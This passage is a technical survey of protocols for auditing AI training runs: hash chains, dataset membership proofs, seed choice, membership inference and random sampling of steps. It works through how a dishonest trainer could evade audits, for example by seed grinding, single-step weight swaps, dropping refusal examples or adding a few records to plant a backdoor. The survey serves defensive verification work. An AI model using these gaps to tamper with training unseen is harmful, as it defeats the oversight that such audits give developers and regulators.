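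This estimate leaves out the weights, gradients and optimizer memory. For Llama 3.1 405B, these take up roughly 5 terabytes if the optimizer's two running averages use four bytes per number and the weights and gradients use two. If each of the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used hashes only its own share, about 300 megabytes, this adds about 3 milliseconds per step at the assumed speed, so the omission is minor.

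The assumed speed is a bigger uncertainty. The design uses a hash function called Poseidon because a zero-knowledge proof can check it with little computation. One Poseidon operation adds about 75 constraints (the elementary equations a proof has to satisfy), while a SHA-256 operation adds about 7,500. But Poseidon is slow outside a proof. Xia and colleagues found that it took 49 times as long as BLAKE3 to hash records of about 200 bytes. A GPU hashing large tensors may do much better, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list measuring the overhead on a realistic run as future work.

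The systems that people have built give a wide range of costs:

| System | What it hashes | Model size | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Six tensors in every layer at every step | 405 billion weights | 0.5–1.5% (estimate) |
| Jin and colleagues | Activations and gradients between groups of layers at every step; weights and optimizer memory every 4 to 16 steps | 8 and 14 billion | 11–36% |
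| Liu and Sharma | Sketch of the weights, optimizer memory and batch at every step | 2 billion | Up to 19%, including recomputing 1% of steps |
| Xia and colleagues | The small set of trained weights and its optimizer memory at every step | 1.5 and 7 billion | Under 1%, excluding the cost of exact arithmetic |

Xia and colleagues' figure is low because they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. A complete training state for their smaller model is only 39 megabytes. Jin and colleagues' result is a better indication of the slowdown to expect in full training. Their system hashes at fewer points within the model than the 405-billion-weight design would, and it still slowed training by at least 11 percent on language models. Most of the slowdown came from hashing, which made the GPUs stop and wait. The percentage slowdown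 shrank as models grew, and hashing in parallel with the computation should reduce it further. Cutting it from 11 percent to 1 percent would still be a large improvement that nobody has yet demonstrated at this scale.

### The two-machine example

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a small network split across two machines. Machine 1 holds the first layer's weights and machine 2 holds the second's. After each multiplication comes ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The optimizer has no memory. With single numbers in place of the paper's matrices, let the weights be 2 and 1, the input 3, the correct answer 9 and the learning rate 0.1. One step then goes as follows:

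1. Machine 1 multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, and ReLU leaves the 6 unchanged. The machine publishes roots of its input (3), the product (6) and the activation (6), and sends the activation to machine 2.
2. Machine 2 multiplies 1 by 6 and applies ReLU, which again gives 6. It publishes the corresponding three roots.
3. The output is 3 too low. Machine 2 computes a gradient of −18 for its own weight, publishes the root of the gradient and sends an error signal of −3 back.
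4. Machine 1 computes a gradient of −9 for its weight and publishes the root.
5. The machines update their weights to 2.9 and 2.8, and the trainer publishes the combined weight root.

The trainer has now published nine roots. A device the verifier controls has also recorded a root for each of the two messages between the machines.

The paper then lists the checks that a proof would carry out on one number computed by machine 1. The proof first confirms that the private specification matches its hash in the initial commitment. Five checks follow, and each exposes a different kind of dishonesty:

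- **(a) Input.** The trainer supplies the input with a membership proof against the input root for that step. This exposes a trainer who trained on an input of 1, published its root, and now presents the prescribed 3.
- **(b) Weight.** The trainer supplies the weight with a membership proof against the combined weight root. This exposes a trainer who ran the step with a swapped weight of 4 and presents that 4, although the root in the chain covers a weight of 2.
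- **(c) Product.** The proof multiplies the input by the weight and compares the result with the published product. This exposes a trainer who presents the correct 3 and 2 to pass the first two checks but used something else in the run. With an input of 1 the published product would be 2, and with a weight of 4 it would be 12, but the proof expects 6.
- **(d) Activation.** The proof looks up the result of ReLU and compares it with the published activation. This exposes a trainer who multiplied correctly and then substituted an activation computed from other data or by another model.
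- **(e) Message.** The proof looks for the same activation in the recorded network traffic. This exposes a trainer who publishes roots for the prescribed computation while its machines run a different one, as long as the messages differ at the place the verifier checks.

Check (a) does not compare the input with the dataset, so a trainer who trains on an input of 1, publishes the root of 1 and presents 1 will pass it. The product and activation are then 2, the message contains 2, and the other four checks also pass. The listed checks therefore miss a simple data swap, even though the statement they are supposed to prove mentions the dataset root.

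The five checks also miss a simple weight swap, because none of them uses the gradient roots or the new weight root. Suppose the trainer finishes the step correctly but publishes a combined root for the weights 4 and 2.8 instead of 2.9 and 2.8. Every check on the current step passes. In the next step, check (b) compares the 4 with a root that covers a 4, so that check passes too.

A smaller omission is that the proof's public outputs leave out the weight root from check (b). They include the roots of the input, product and activation, which the verifier compares with the chain. Without the weight root, the verifier can't confirm that the proof used the one in the chain. Adding it would take another 32 bytes.

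The listing illustrates only one multiplication in the forward pass. Under the protocol described elsewhere in the paper, the step proof must also verify the weight update. The paper explains that a proof of a single layer assumes the roots of its inputs are correct, because a false input root won't match the output of the previous layer. This works in the middle of the network, but the first layer has no previous layer to check against, so the trainer has to connect its input to the dataset. Similarly, the weights can only be checked against the previous step's update. An implementer who copied only the five checks would leave out both connections.

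### The full set of conditions

The paper's formal definition lists seven conditions, U1 to U7, that an honest run must satisfy:

| Condition | What must be true | What it rules out | Covered by checks (a) to (e)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | The step commitments form a chain from the initial commitment to the link the verifier signed | Rewriting the record | No; the verifier checks the chain separately |
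| U2 | The program behind the proof matches the committed specification | Changing the declared procedure | No; the listing checks the specification's hash first |
| U3 | Every batch and random number follows from the committed dataset, seed and specification | Data swaps | No |
| U4 | The genesis step was correct | A false start | No; it has its own proof |
| U5 | At every step, the batch and old weights produce the new weights and the observed traffic | Weight swaps | Only part of the traffic, through (e) |
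| U6 | Every recorded operation is correct | False intermediate results | Only the forward pass, through (c) and (d) |
| U7 | Each layer's output root is the next layer's input root | Replacing activations between layers | No |

A verifier needs both U3 and U5, because a data swap can satisfy U5 and a weight swap can satisfy U3. Together they cover both kinds of swap if "weights" in U5 includes the optimizer's memory.

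The current protocol tests three of the seven conditions, U5, U6 and U7, only at the steps, layers and numbers that the audit seed selects, so a false transition elsewhere can go undetected. The paper classes U1 to U4 as public conditions that the verifier always checks. This is simple for the chain in U1, because the links and the signature are public. U3 is harder to check because the records, the batches and the shuffling seed are all private. A verifier who sees only the root of a batch can't tell whether its records came from the committed dataset, and so needs a proof that connects the batch to the dataset.

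## Linking each batch to the committed dataset

A batch root on its own doesn't stop a data swap. At step 500, trainer B can publish a correct root of its undeclared test questions and later open any of them with a valid membership proof.

The verifier therefore needs two membership proofs for every record it checks, one linking the record to the batch root and the other linking it to the dataset root in the initial commitment. Trainer B can't produce the second proof for a test question. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving that training added the random noise needed to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset. The system requires a dataset proof for every record in every batch. It also carries the dataset root from each step's proof into the next, so the trainer can't switch to another dataset partway through.

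Both paths must start from the same record. A verifier who can see the record can easily check this, but a zero-knowledge proof has to establish it explicitly. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis by a different Sharma from the co-author of *Training Witnesses*, describes a protocol for a bank that suspects another company of training on its customer records. The trainer commits to its data twice, column by column for the arithmetic and row by row for comparison with the bank's records. The protocol does not yet prove that the two commitments contain the same data, so a dishonest trainer could train on one dataset and submit another for comparison. Sharma makes adding this proof the highest priority for future work.

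Text also goes through two conversions before it reaches the model's first layer. A tokenizer splits it into numbered tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table called the embedding. If the dataset root covers raw text and the step root covers the first layer's input, the proof has to repeat both conversions. If the dataset is hashed after tokenization, the proof only has to repeat the table lookup.

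### Omitted, repeated and reordered records

A membership proof shows that a record was eligible for training, but not that it belonged in a particular batch. If the dataset contained a recipe, a news report, a poem and a page of code, the trainer could use the poem four times and skip the rest, and all four membership proofs would be valid. A trainer could likewise commit to a dataset that includes examples of refusing dangerous requests, then leave those examples out of every batch.

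The order of the records also affects the result. The one-weight model reaches 3.11 if it trains on x = 3 with answer 9 and then on x = 1 with answer 5. It reaches 2.93 in the opposite order, even though both runs use each record once. With millions of records, a trainer can choose among an enormous number of orders, and Choi and colleagues cite an earlier attack that steers a model just by reordering legitimate data.

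The verifier therefore has to check that each batch matches the schedule. Suppose the dataset has a million records and each batch has 100. A public algorithm uses a seed to shuffle the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Step 1 takes the first 100 numbers on the shuffled list, and step 500 takes entries 49,901 to 50,000. If entry 49,901 is 7,312, then the first record in batch 500 must be record 7,312, and its membership proof must lead to that position in the dataset. Each number appears once per pass through the data, so a trainer who skips or repeats a record must put a wrong record in at least one scheduled position.

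In *OVIG*, the party that commissions the training publishes the seeds and data order before training begins, so anyone with the dataset can reconstruct the batch for every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design instead keeps the seed private and requires a proof. They warn that their guarantee doesn't cover ordering rules missing from the specification. For example, if the data-loading program silently drops long documents, the specification has to include that rule.

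Abdolmaleki and colleagues nearly fix which records go into each batch. They hash a batch number into the seed for the noise and require the membership proofs to match that number, but their protocol for a training step has no rule for turning the number into record positions. Unless an implementer adds one, the trainer could choose which records each batch contains.

### Who should choose the seed, and when

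The trainer must commit to the dataset before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise, a trainer that knows the shuffle will send record 7,312 to step 500 can put the data it wants for that step in position 7,312. The seed must also be final before training starts, because a trainer that can change it later can choose the data order to suit the current weights.

A trainer who chooses the seed alone can try many and keep the one it likes best, which is known as seed grinding. For example, it might want three particular records to fall in the last 1 percent of the run, where they are likely to leave a stronger trace in the model. A random shuffle does this about once in a million tries, and a computer can try a million seeds quickly. But grinding can't control the positions of a large number of records. The chance that a thousand chosen records all fall in the last 1 percent is 0.01^1,000, so no amount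 of computing would be enough.

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer specifies the seed, so it can try many seeds and choose one that suits it before publishing the initial commitment. Deriving the seed from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, doesn't prevent this, because the trainer can try different values of the extra number r or add a space to one document, either of which changes the seed.

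Abdolmaleki and colleagues combine a secret random number k with a hash:

s = k ⊕ H( Com(k) || context )

Com(k) is a commitment to k, the context includes the dataset root and the step number, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. After publishing Com(k), the trainer can't change k without detection. The authors prove that s looks random if k is random. But the trainer knows every input to this formula and can calculate s for a million values of k before committing to one. The authors suggest adding a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times.

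The trainer must publish the initial commitment, which covers the dataset and a secret number, before the beacon or the verifier publishes a random number. A hash of the secret and random numbers becomes the training seed. Neither side can steer the seed, and the secret number keeps the data order private. The trainer could still abandon a run with an unfavorable seed and register another, so the verifier should keep a record of abandoned registrations.

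The training seed has to be separate from the audit seed. The trainer needs the training seed to run the schedule, so if the audit used the same seed, the trainer would know from the start which steps the verifier would check.

Some trainers receive data in installments and start training before they have all of it. Choi and colleagues handle this by deriving a new seed for each installment. This works as long as each installment is large enough that the trainer can't search through its possible orders. A beacon could also supply a new number for each installment.

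### A sampler that can hide its choices

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues describe a batch sampler for fine-tuning a language model. Each leaf of the dataset's Merkle tree is the hash H(x || y || meta), where x is an instruction, y is the desired answer, and meta lists the record's source, its license, and a fingerprint of the code that prepared the record. A proof about a batch can therefore show that every record in it had an approved license.

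In public mode, the trainer and verifier share a seed. A generator turns the seed and the step number into record numbers, and the trainer supplies a membership proof for each record. The verifier generates the same numbers and compares them with the trainer's, which catches omissions, repetitions and changes of order.

In the index-hiding mode, the trainer keeps the record numbers secret. Otherwise, a company that supplied part of the data and knows where its records are in the list could work out when the trainer used them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the trainer knows record numbers and paths that lead to the dataset root. To enforce the schedule as well, the proof must derive the record numbers from a secret seed that the trainer committed to before the run. The authors describe a secret random number that seeds the generator for the whole run, so an implementer should make the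 trainer commit to this number in advance.

Hidden record numbers also prevent outsiders from replaying the run. The paper therefore suggests mixing the modes, for example by making every tenth epoch public. But the trainer knows which epochs will be public. If the proofs for the hidden epochs show only that the records belong to the committed dataset, the trainer can follow the schedule in the public epochs and choose whichever of those records it prefers in the hidden ones.

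The sampler can also limit how often training uses each category of record. The rule for one epoch is

Σ M·e(t) ≤ γ

Here e(t) is a list of zeros and ones marking the records used at step t, M sorts those records into categories, and γ lists the maximum for each category. Suppose the limits are 1,000 medical records and 20,000 general ones, and each batch contains 4 medical and 60 general records. After 250 steps, the totals are 1,000 and 15,000. One more medical record would exceed the limit, and the trainer could no longer produce a valid proof for the epoch. The verifier learns that the totals are within the limits without learning which records the trainer used.

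These quotas are only upper limits, so a trainer could meet the medical quota by using no medical records, or by using the same record in 1,000 steps. A minimum for each category would catch missing medical data, but only the schedule determines how often the trainer uses each record.

Akgül and colleagues tested their system on sets of 200,000 and 120,000 instruction-and-answer pairs and reported no quota violations. Their software stops when it detects a violation, so every run that finishes has none. This result shows that honest runs can stay within the quotas but is weak evidence about how well the system withstands an attack.

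### How many inputs the verifier must open

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a formula for catching a trainer who uses more data than it declared. Let a be the ratio of data used to data declared, so a trainer who declares one million records and uses two million has a = 2. A fraction 1/a of the training inputs comes from the committed dataset, and the remaining 1 − 1/a does not.

The verifier waits until the trainer has published its records, then asks it to open Q inputs chosen at random. To open an input, the trainer reveals it, or proves in zero knowledge what it is, along with its path to the dataset root. Each opening lands on a declared record with probability 1/a, in which case the verifier finds nothing wrong. All Q openings do so with probability (1/a)^Q, so the probability of catching the trainer is

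P = 1 − a^(−Q)

For a 99 percent chance of detection, a^(−Q) can be at most 0.01. Solving for Q gives Q ≥ ln(100) / ln(a). The authors work out the cases a = 10, a = 2 and a = 1.1, and the same calculation covers smaller amounts:

| Undeclared share of inputs | a | Openings for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 |
| 9.1% | 1.1 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 4,603 |
| 0.001% | 1.00001 | 460,515 |

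For small swaps, the number of openings needed is about 4.6 divided by the undeclared share, so a swap one-tenth the size takes ten times as many openings to find. The 0.1 percent row describes trainer B, who replaced one batch in a run of 1,000 steps, and the last row describes one replaced batch in a run of 100,000 steps.

The formula was developed for enforcing limits on computation, where a few extra records make no difference. For that purpose, the paper suggests about 10 openings, which would catch a doubling of the data 99.9 percent of the time. The same 10 openings would find trainer B's test questions only 1 percent of the time.

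A verifier can do better by spreading its openings across the run. Trainer B replaced a whole batch, so opening one record from each of the 1,000 steps will certainly find the swap. But if each batch holds 100 records, trainer B could instead put one test question in each of 100 batches. One opening per step would then have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one question.

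Opening thousands of inputs can take little GPU time. By the paper's estimates, a zero-knowledge proof needs about 1,500 constraints to check one path, and a GPU can prove about a million constraints a second. Checking two paths for each of 4,603 records would take one GPU about 14 seconds, plus the time to hash the records and prove that they follow the schedule.

However, the formula assumes that the trainer published roots of the inputs it actually used. If trainer B trained on a different batch but published the root of the prescribed one, every record the verifier opened would be correct. To catch the swap, the verifier would have to recompute step 500 or obtain a proof of it.

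### Showing that a record was not used

To prove that a run used a record, the trainer only has to identify one step and show that its batch contained the record and that the transition was true. Proving that the run never used the record is harder because a single false transition can hide its use, so the evidence must cover every step.

If every batch follows the schedule and every transition is correct, the verifier only has to check whether the record is in the committed dataset. Sorting the Merkle tree's leaves by hash allows a short proof that the record is absent, which an ordinary Merkle tree doesn't. The trainer opens two neighboring leaves, one with a hash below the missing record's and one with a hash above it. If the leaves are in order, the record can't be anywhere else in the tree, so the trainer also has to prove that it sorted them correctly.

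Sharma uses a related tool called a zero-knowledge set, which lets its owner prove that an item is or isn't in the set without revealing the other items. The bank commits to the records it has authorized for use, and the auditor checks each training record against that set. Each check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. At that rate, checking a hundred million records would take 2 terabytes and about five days on one processor. The thesis tested the protocol only on simple statistical models with up to 23 input features, which are far simpler than language models.

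Liu and Sharma built their system to answer both membership queries (whether the run used a sample) and exclusion queries (whether the run left it out).

An ordinary hash of a batch is no help in finding one question inside it. Liu and Sharma therefore record a second kind of fingerprint, a rolling hash of every passage of L tokens. For a passage of three tokens, it is

(token 1 × a² + token 2 × a + token 3) mod p

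where a is a fixed base and p is a large prime number. Suppose the tokens are 5, 2, 7 and 4, and a is 10. The first passage gives 527. To get the next one, the program subtracts 500, multiplies by 10 and adds 4, which gives 274. It can therefore move through a long text without starting again for each passage. A batch of m tokens produces m − L + 1 of these hashes.

Someone who knows a and p can easily construct two passages with the same rolling hash, so the rolling hash is useful for searching but does not commit anyone to a particular passage. The system therefore also records a cryptographic hash of the whole batch, which fixes the batch's contents.

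A reader can look for a test question in the training record by calculating the question's rolling hashes and searching for them. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes returns a false match but never misses an item it contains. A search that finds no match is therefore reliable for the batches in the record, but a match needs a further check.

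Readers with the training data and the model can run both kinds of query. Readers with only the model's weights can still check that the trainer kept the evaluation questions out of training. Readers who can only send prompts to the model can't run either kind of query, because they can't match the model to its training record.

A negative answer does not cover batches missing from the record. It also covers only exact passages, so a test question that had been translated or given different numbers would not match, even though it might teach the model the same answer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes membership in training data as "an inherently fuzzy concept" and calls for definitions that also consider where data came from and how the developer processed it. The verifier therefore needs an agreement in advance on what counts as the same record.

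### What a model's memory can reveal

Another approach is to test the model itself. Models are usually better at predicting text they have trained on than similar text they haven't seen. In 2023, Choi and colleagues measured this for a record d by subtracting the model's loss on d from its average loss on records held out of training. A large positive difference suggests that the model has memorized d.

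In one experiment, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights was trained for 18,000 steps, and a copy was saved every 1,000 steps. Scores for the data in each 1,000-step segment were highest in the copy saved right after that segment, then slowly fell in later copies. Published models with up to 1 billion weights showed the same pattern. A verifier with the saved copies can therefore check whether the model learned from the declared data at about the declared time.

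The test detects omitted data well. When the researchers left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's records, they could consistently distinguish the segment from honest ones by scoring only 1 percent of the training data. The score gives an upper estimate of how much is missing, so the verifier still needs to rerun a suspicious segment to confirm the omission.

Memory scores do not detect added data. The researchers increased the data in a single segment by either 50 percent with more web text or 5 percent with computer code. The scores showed no difference, because the model had still learned the declared records and the verifier had no reason to test records it didn't know about. The weights did change by an unusually large amount in those segments, so the researchers knew where to rerun training, and rerunning it exposed the additions.

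A data swap combines omission and addition. A trainer who replaces half a segment's records keeps the amount of training the same, so the weight change won't look unusual, but the missing records should show up in the memory test. If the trainer replaces only a few records, both checks may miss the swap. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions, such as those used to plant a backdoor.

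*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, presents a test based on the rough trace that training order leaves in a language model. The test can help show that a model came from a particular run, but it compares the model with a known list of records, so it doesn't check for undeclared ones. Liu and Sharma likewise object that, for this whole family of methods, evidence that the model learned the declared data doesn't rule out additional data.

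A verifier has a better chance of detecting added data if they can guess what it is. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has trained on a particular dataset by having two models score the same text and comparing how each ranks its predictions. The rankings agree more closely if neither model has trained on the dataset than if one has. The test correctly ruled out training on every unused dataset they tried, and never ruled it out for a dataset that a model had used. It could help a verifier who suspects that a trainer used a well-known set of test questions, but it works only on whole datasets and needs the model's token probabilities.

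Even strong evidence that a model memorized something may not show which record it was trained on. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that standard tests can't distinguish training on an exact record from training on others with much the same content. A model may recognize a test question because the committed dataset contains a web page that discusses it. A positive result is therefore a reason to recheck the training steps, but the trainer may still have followed the schedule exactly.

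## The chance that a random check finds a swap

Recomputing every training step takes about as much compute as the original run, so verifiers usually check a random sample. The chance of finding a swap this way depends mainly on how many false steps the swap leaves in the record. A lasting data swap leaves many, while a weight swap may leave only one.

### Freezing the records before choosing the steps

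In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a fixed function turns an audit seed into a list of steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The verifier reveals the seed only after signing the last link of the trainer's hash chain. Until then, the published commitment to the seed has to hide it, because a trainer who knew the list during the run would need to train honestly only at the listed steps.

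Xia and colleagues specify a public beacon as the source of randomness. The auditor acknowledges the finished record, waits for the beacon's next number, and hashes that number with the last link of the chain to get the audit seed. Neither party controls the seed, provided the auditor accepts only one record per run and the rules fix in advance which beacon number applies. Otherwise the trainer could choose among several selections of what to check.

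### The sampling formula

Let a run have N steps, of which k are false, and let the verifier check s different steps chosen at random. C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N, and each choice is equally likely. The verifier misses every false step only if all s choices come from the N − k true steps, which can happen in C(N − k, s) ways. The chance of sampling at least one false step is therefore

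P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

If two of five steps are false and a random check covers two different steps, there are ten possible pairs. Seven of them include at least one false step, so P, the chance of finding a swap, is 70 percent.

For long runs, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. Each false step has a chance of s/N of landing in the sample, so the chance that all k stay out of it is about (1 − s/N)^k. For a run of 100,000 steps, the results are:

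| False steps | Chance of sampling at least one with 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 36,900 |
| 100 | 63% | about 4,500 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | about 460 |

If a fixed share of the steps is false, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. *SciCheck*, which checks segments of many steps, needs to check 29 segments for a 95 percent chance of exposing a run in which the scientist skipped a tenth of the segments. But if the number of false steps is fixed, a run ten times as long needs about ten times as many checks.

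These figures hold only if the verifier recognizes every false step in its sample, which requires checking the batch and the optimizer's memory as well as the weights. If it recognizes only half of them, its chance of exposing a run with 100 false steps falls from 63 to about 39 percent.

### Why a weight swap is harder to find

If a trainer replaces 1 percent of the batches in a 100,000-step run with undeclared data, 1,000 steps are false, and a verifier who checks 1,000 steps at random will almost certainly find at least one of them. If the trainer uses a different dataset throughout, virtually every step is false, so a single check is enough.

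A weight swap can replace the entire model in one step. Comparing the weights at the end of each step with those at the start of the next exposes a swap made between steps, but a swap inside a step may leave only that step false. If one step in a run of 100,000 is false, a random check of 1,000 steps has a 1 percent chance of including it.

Xia and colleagues count a step as a violation only if the verifier's check would reject it, so an auditor who recomputes single steps can't count every step after a swap as a chance to detect it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise write that checks catch a single targeted bad step with a probability of roughly the number of steps checked divided by the total, "not with cryptographic certainty".

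The number of false steps is therefore a poor measure of how much a swap matters. A thousand undeclared batches are 1 percent of the training, and the verifier will almost certainly find them. Swapping in a model that took months to train elsewhere takes only one false step, which the same verifier will probably miss. Swapping the data in one batch is just as hard to find, though it usually changes the model far less.

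The chance of catching a single false step rises only in proportion to the number of steps checked. Xia and colleagues found that for a 90 percent chance, a verifier has to check 180 steps of a 200-step run, which is nearly as much work as repeating the whole run.

The verifier can also concentrate its checks on suspicious steps. In the system built by Xia and colleagues, the trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight update at every step, and the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these values are. Suppose a verifier with 1,000 checks picks 500 steps at random from the 1,000 highest-ranked and another 500 from all the steps it hasn't yet selected. If the one false step is among the 1,000 highest-ranked, the chance of checking it rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent. Otherwise, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

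Replacing the whole model would normally change the weights much more than an ordinary update does, so an accurate report of the size of each update should rank the swap near the top. But the trainer writes the report, and the verifier can confirm it only for the steps it replays. The verifier can therefore use the ranking to choose some of those steps and should choose the rest at random.

### Replaying whole intervals

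If the trainer saves its complete training state only at intervals, the verifier can restore one saved state, rerun the steps up to the next one, and compare the result with the record.

If each interval has L steps, the run has N/L intervals. One false transition lies in exactly one of them. A verifier who replays m intervals at random therefore catches it with probability

m ÷ (N/L) = mL/N

The chance that a random check finds a swap is the share of the run that the verifier replays. With 100,000 steps and intervals of 100, replaying ten intervals means rerunning 1,000 steps, which gives a 1 percent chance. Replaying 1,000 separately chosen steps would give the same chance. In *SciCheck*'s runs, ten segments of 50 steps made up between 1.5 and 12 percent of the training, so replaying them had that chance of catching a scientist who tampered with one segment.

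Checking whole intervals instead of separate steps is less likely to find false steps that are next to each other. If a trainer used undeclared data for 100 steps in a row and those steps fill one interval, replaying ten intervals has a 1 percent chance of finding them, while replaying 1,000 separate steps has a 63 percent chance. If the 100 false steps are in 100 different intervals, replaying ten intervals has a slightly better chance than replaying separate steps, at 65 percent. Shorter intervals make the audit more reliable against a concentrated data swap, but the trainer has to save more states.

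Xia and colleagues select individual steps and rerun the training from the preceding saved state only as far as the selected step. Early steps in an interval are more likely to be checked than late ones, because a replay that reaches a late step also passes through the earlier ones. If the verifier continued to the next saved state, every step in the interval would have the same chance of being checked, but the replay would take more computation.

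The calculation also holds only if the intervals join up into one run. *SciCheck* as described doesn't require this, so a scientist could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another. The record might then contain no false transition to find, however large the sample. *SciCheck* notes that comparing the published hashes would close this gap.

### Checking parts of a step

The verifier can also sample parts of a step. Jin and colleagues divide the model into groups of layers and the run into groups of steps. The client who paid for the training then selects blocks to check, each covering one group of layers during one group of steps. Jin and colleagues note that smaller blocks improve detection when the share of the run checked stays the same.

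For example, dividing a model into ten groups of layers turns a 100,000-step run into a million one-step blocks. Checking 10,000 blocks takes about as much computation as checking 1,000 whole steps. A swap that replaces the weights in all ten groups normally makes ten blocks false, so the chance of finding it rises from 1 percent to 9.6 percent. The chance stays at 1 percent if the trainer replaces the weights in only one group.

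In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier samples individual numbers because a zero-knowledge proof of every multiplication would be far too large. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, one layer's queries for 2,048 tokens form a table of about 34 million entries, each the sum of 16,384 products.

If a share f of the entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries are all correct is (1 − f)^n. The authors want this chance to be no more than 10^−20 when 1 percent of the entries are wrong. For small f, the required number is approximately

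n = ln(10^20) / f = 46.05 / 0.01 = 4,605

If only 0.1 percent of the entries are wrong, the same confidence takes 46,052 checks. If a single entry is wrong, 4,605 checks have about a 0.014 percent chance of including it. The protocol checks only 500 attention outputs, because they take much more work to verify, and relies mainly on the committed tensors on either side. If 1 percent of the attention outputs are wrong, 500 checks alone have about a 0.7 percent chance of missing every error, which is much higher than 10^−20.

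These limits matter most for small changes. If all the weights are swapped, almost every new weight is wrong, so checking a few of them exposes the swap if the verifier has selected the right step. A verifier who reruns the step with exactly reproducible arithmetic doesn't need to sample entries, because comparing hashes of the complete result detects even one wrong number.

### The blueprint's error bound

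Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine these risks into an upper limit on the chance that their verifier accepts a false run. The limit is the sum of five main terms, one for each way the audit can fail:

1. The trainer finds a way to open a published root to data other than the data it committed to.
2. The verifier selects a false step but checks only layers or entries that are correct.
3. The verifier's sample contains no false step.
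4. A zero-knowledge proof passes even though its statement is false.
5. The trainer predicts the audit seed before the records are frozen, or someone opens the seed commitment to a different seed afterward.

Two smaller corrections cover the function that turns the seed into a selection and the possibility of forging the verifier's signature.

The paper's headline figure of 4.3 in 100,000 comes from the third term. It assumes that the verifier checks 1,000 steps and that 1 percent of all steps are false, since 0.99^1,000 is about 0.000043. In a 100,000-step run, that means 1,000 false steps, so the figure applies to a trainer who cheats repeatedly. If only one step is false, the same term is 0.99999^1,000, or about 0.99, so a trainer who makes one weight swap would escape this audit about 99 times out of 100. The paper describes the protocol as "detection-grade" and doesn't present it as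 a cryptographic guarantee for the whole run.

The paper treats the third term as the largest, but the second can be larger if the verifier checks too few layers. Suppose half the layers in a false step are wrong and the verifier checks ten layers in each of 1,000 steps. The part of the second term for missed layers is then 1,000 × 0.5^10, or about 0.98, so the limit is almost useless. With 30 layers per step, that part falls below one in a million. The sum can greatly overstate the real risk because it adds up the chance of a miss at every checked step. Still, an implementer has to set the number of layers as well as the number of steps before quoting the 4.3 figure.

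The figure also requires many more full-step proofs than the authors expect in ordinary use. These proofs take a lot of computation, so the sample budget includes only ten, along with thousands of less demanding checks on parts of other steps. The ten proofs alone would have a 9.6 percent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 1 percent of the steps.

### Missing records and audits by window

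A missing record has to count as a failed check. Xia and colleagues reject a run if the trainer can't supply a record that the auditor selected. If the auditor's own software fails, the result is "inconclusive" and doesn't count against the trainer.

Saving the complete training state only at intervals makes long retention more practical. One complete state of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 4 terabytes if each weight uses two bytes and each of the optimizer's two running averages uses four bytes per weight. Saving a state every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run would take about 400 terabytes, far less than keeping the weights from every step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that rerunning steps from a saved state works only if the trainer has also committed to everything the rerun needs, such as the position in the data and the order in which the GPUs add numbers.

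If the trainer has less storage, the verifier must check each window of the run before that window's data is gone. In the windowed version of the protocol, the verifier commits to a separate audit seed for each window before it begins. The trainer has to answer every check by a deadline, and a late answer counts as a failure.

Dividing a 100,000-step run into 100 windows, with ten checks in each, still gives a 1 percent chance of catching one false step. But the authors warn that their error bound doesn't automatically apply to windows. Applying it that way would require a separate calculation for each window and a precise model of when each message becomes public.

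Audits by window also need a sampling rule under which earlier selections reveal nothing about later ones. *SciCheck* draws a fixed number of segments for the whole run and reveals them one epoch at a time. The paper notes that once all of them have appeared, the scientist knows that the verifier won't check the rest of the run. It suggests selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability instead. Drawing a new set of checks for every window, whatever happened in the previous ones, has the same effect.

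### Hardware errors that look like cheating

Processors occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate from published measurements that this happens once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of GPU time, or 100 to 1,000 times in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. When the trainer reruns an affected step, the error probably won't happen again, so the new result won't match the record.

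If every error affects a different step of a 100,000-step run, an honest trainer's record contains 100 to 1,000 false steps. A verifier who checks 1,000 steps and rejects the run at the first mismatch would have a 63 to 99.996 percent chance of rejecting this honest trainer. *OVIG* uses the same sampling formula to calculate this chance, with k as the number of intervals in an honest run that would fail the check.

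A weight swap may produce only one mismatch, so the verifier has to investigate every mismatch it finds. Overlooking a few might be reasonable when looking for a lasting data swap, which should produce many. The size of the difference can help, since a complete replacement usually moves the weights much further than one training step, but smaller changes are harder to judge. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that finding a reliable statistical test to tell hardware errors from deliberate changes is an open problem, and they warn that a sophisticated trainer could pass off deliberate changes as errors.

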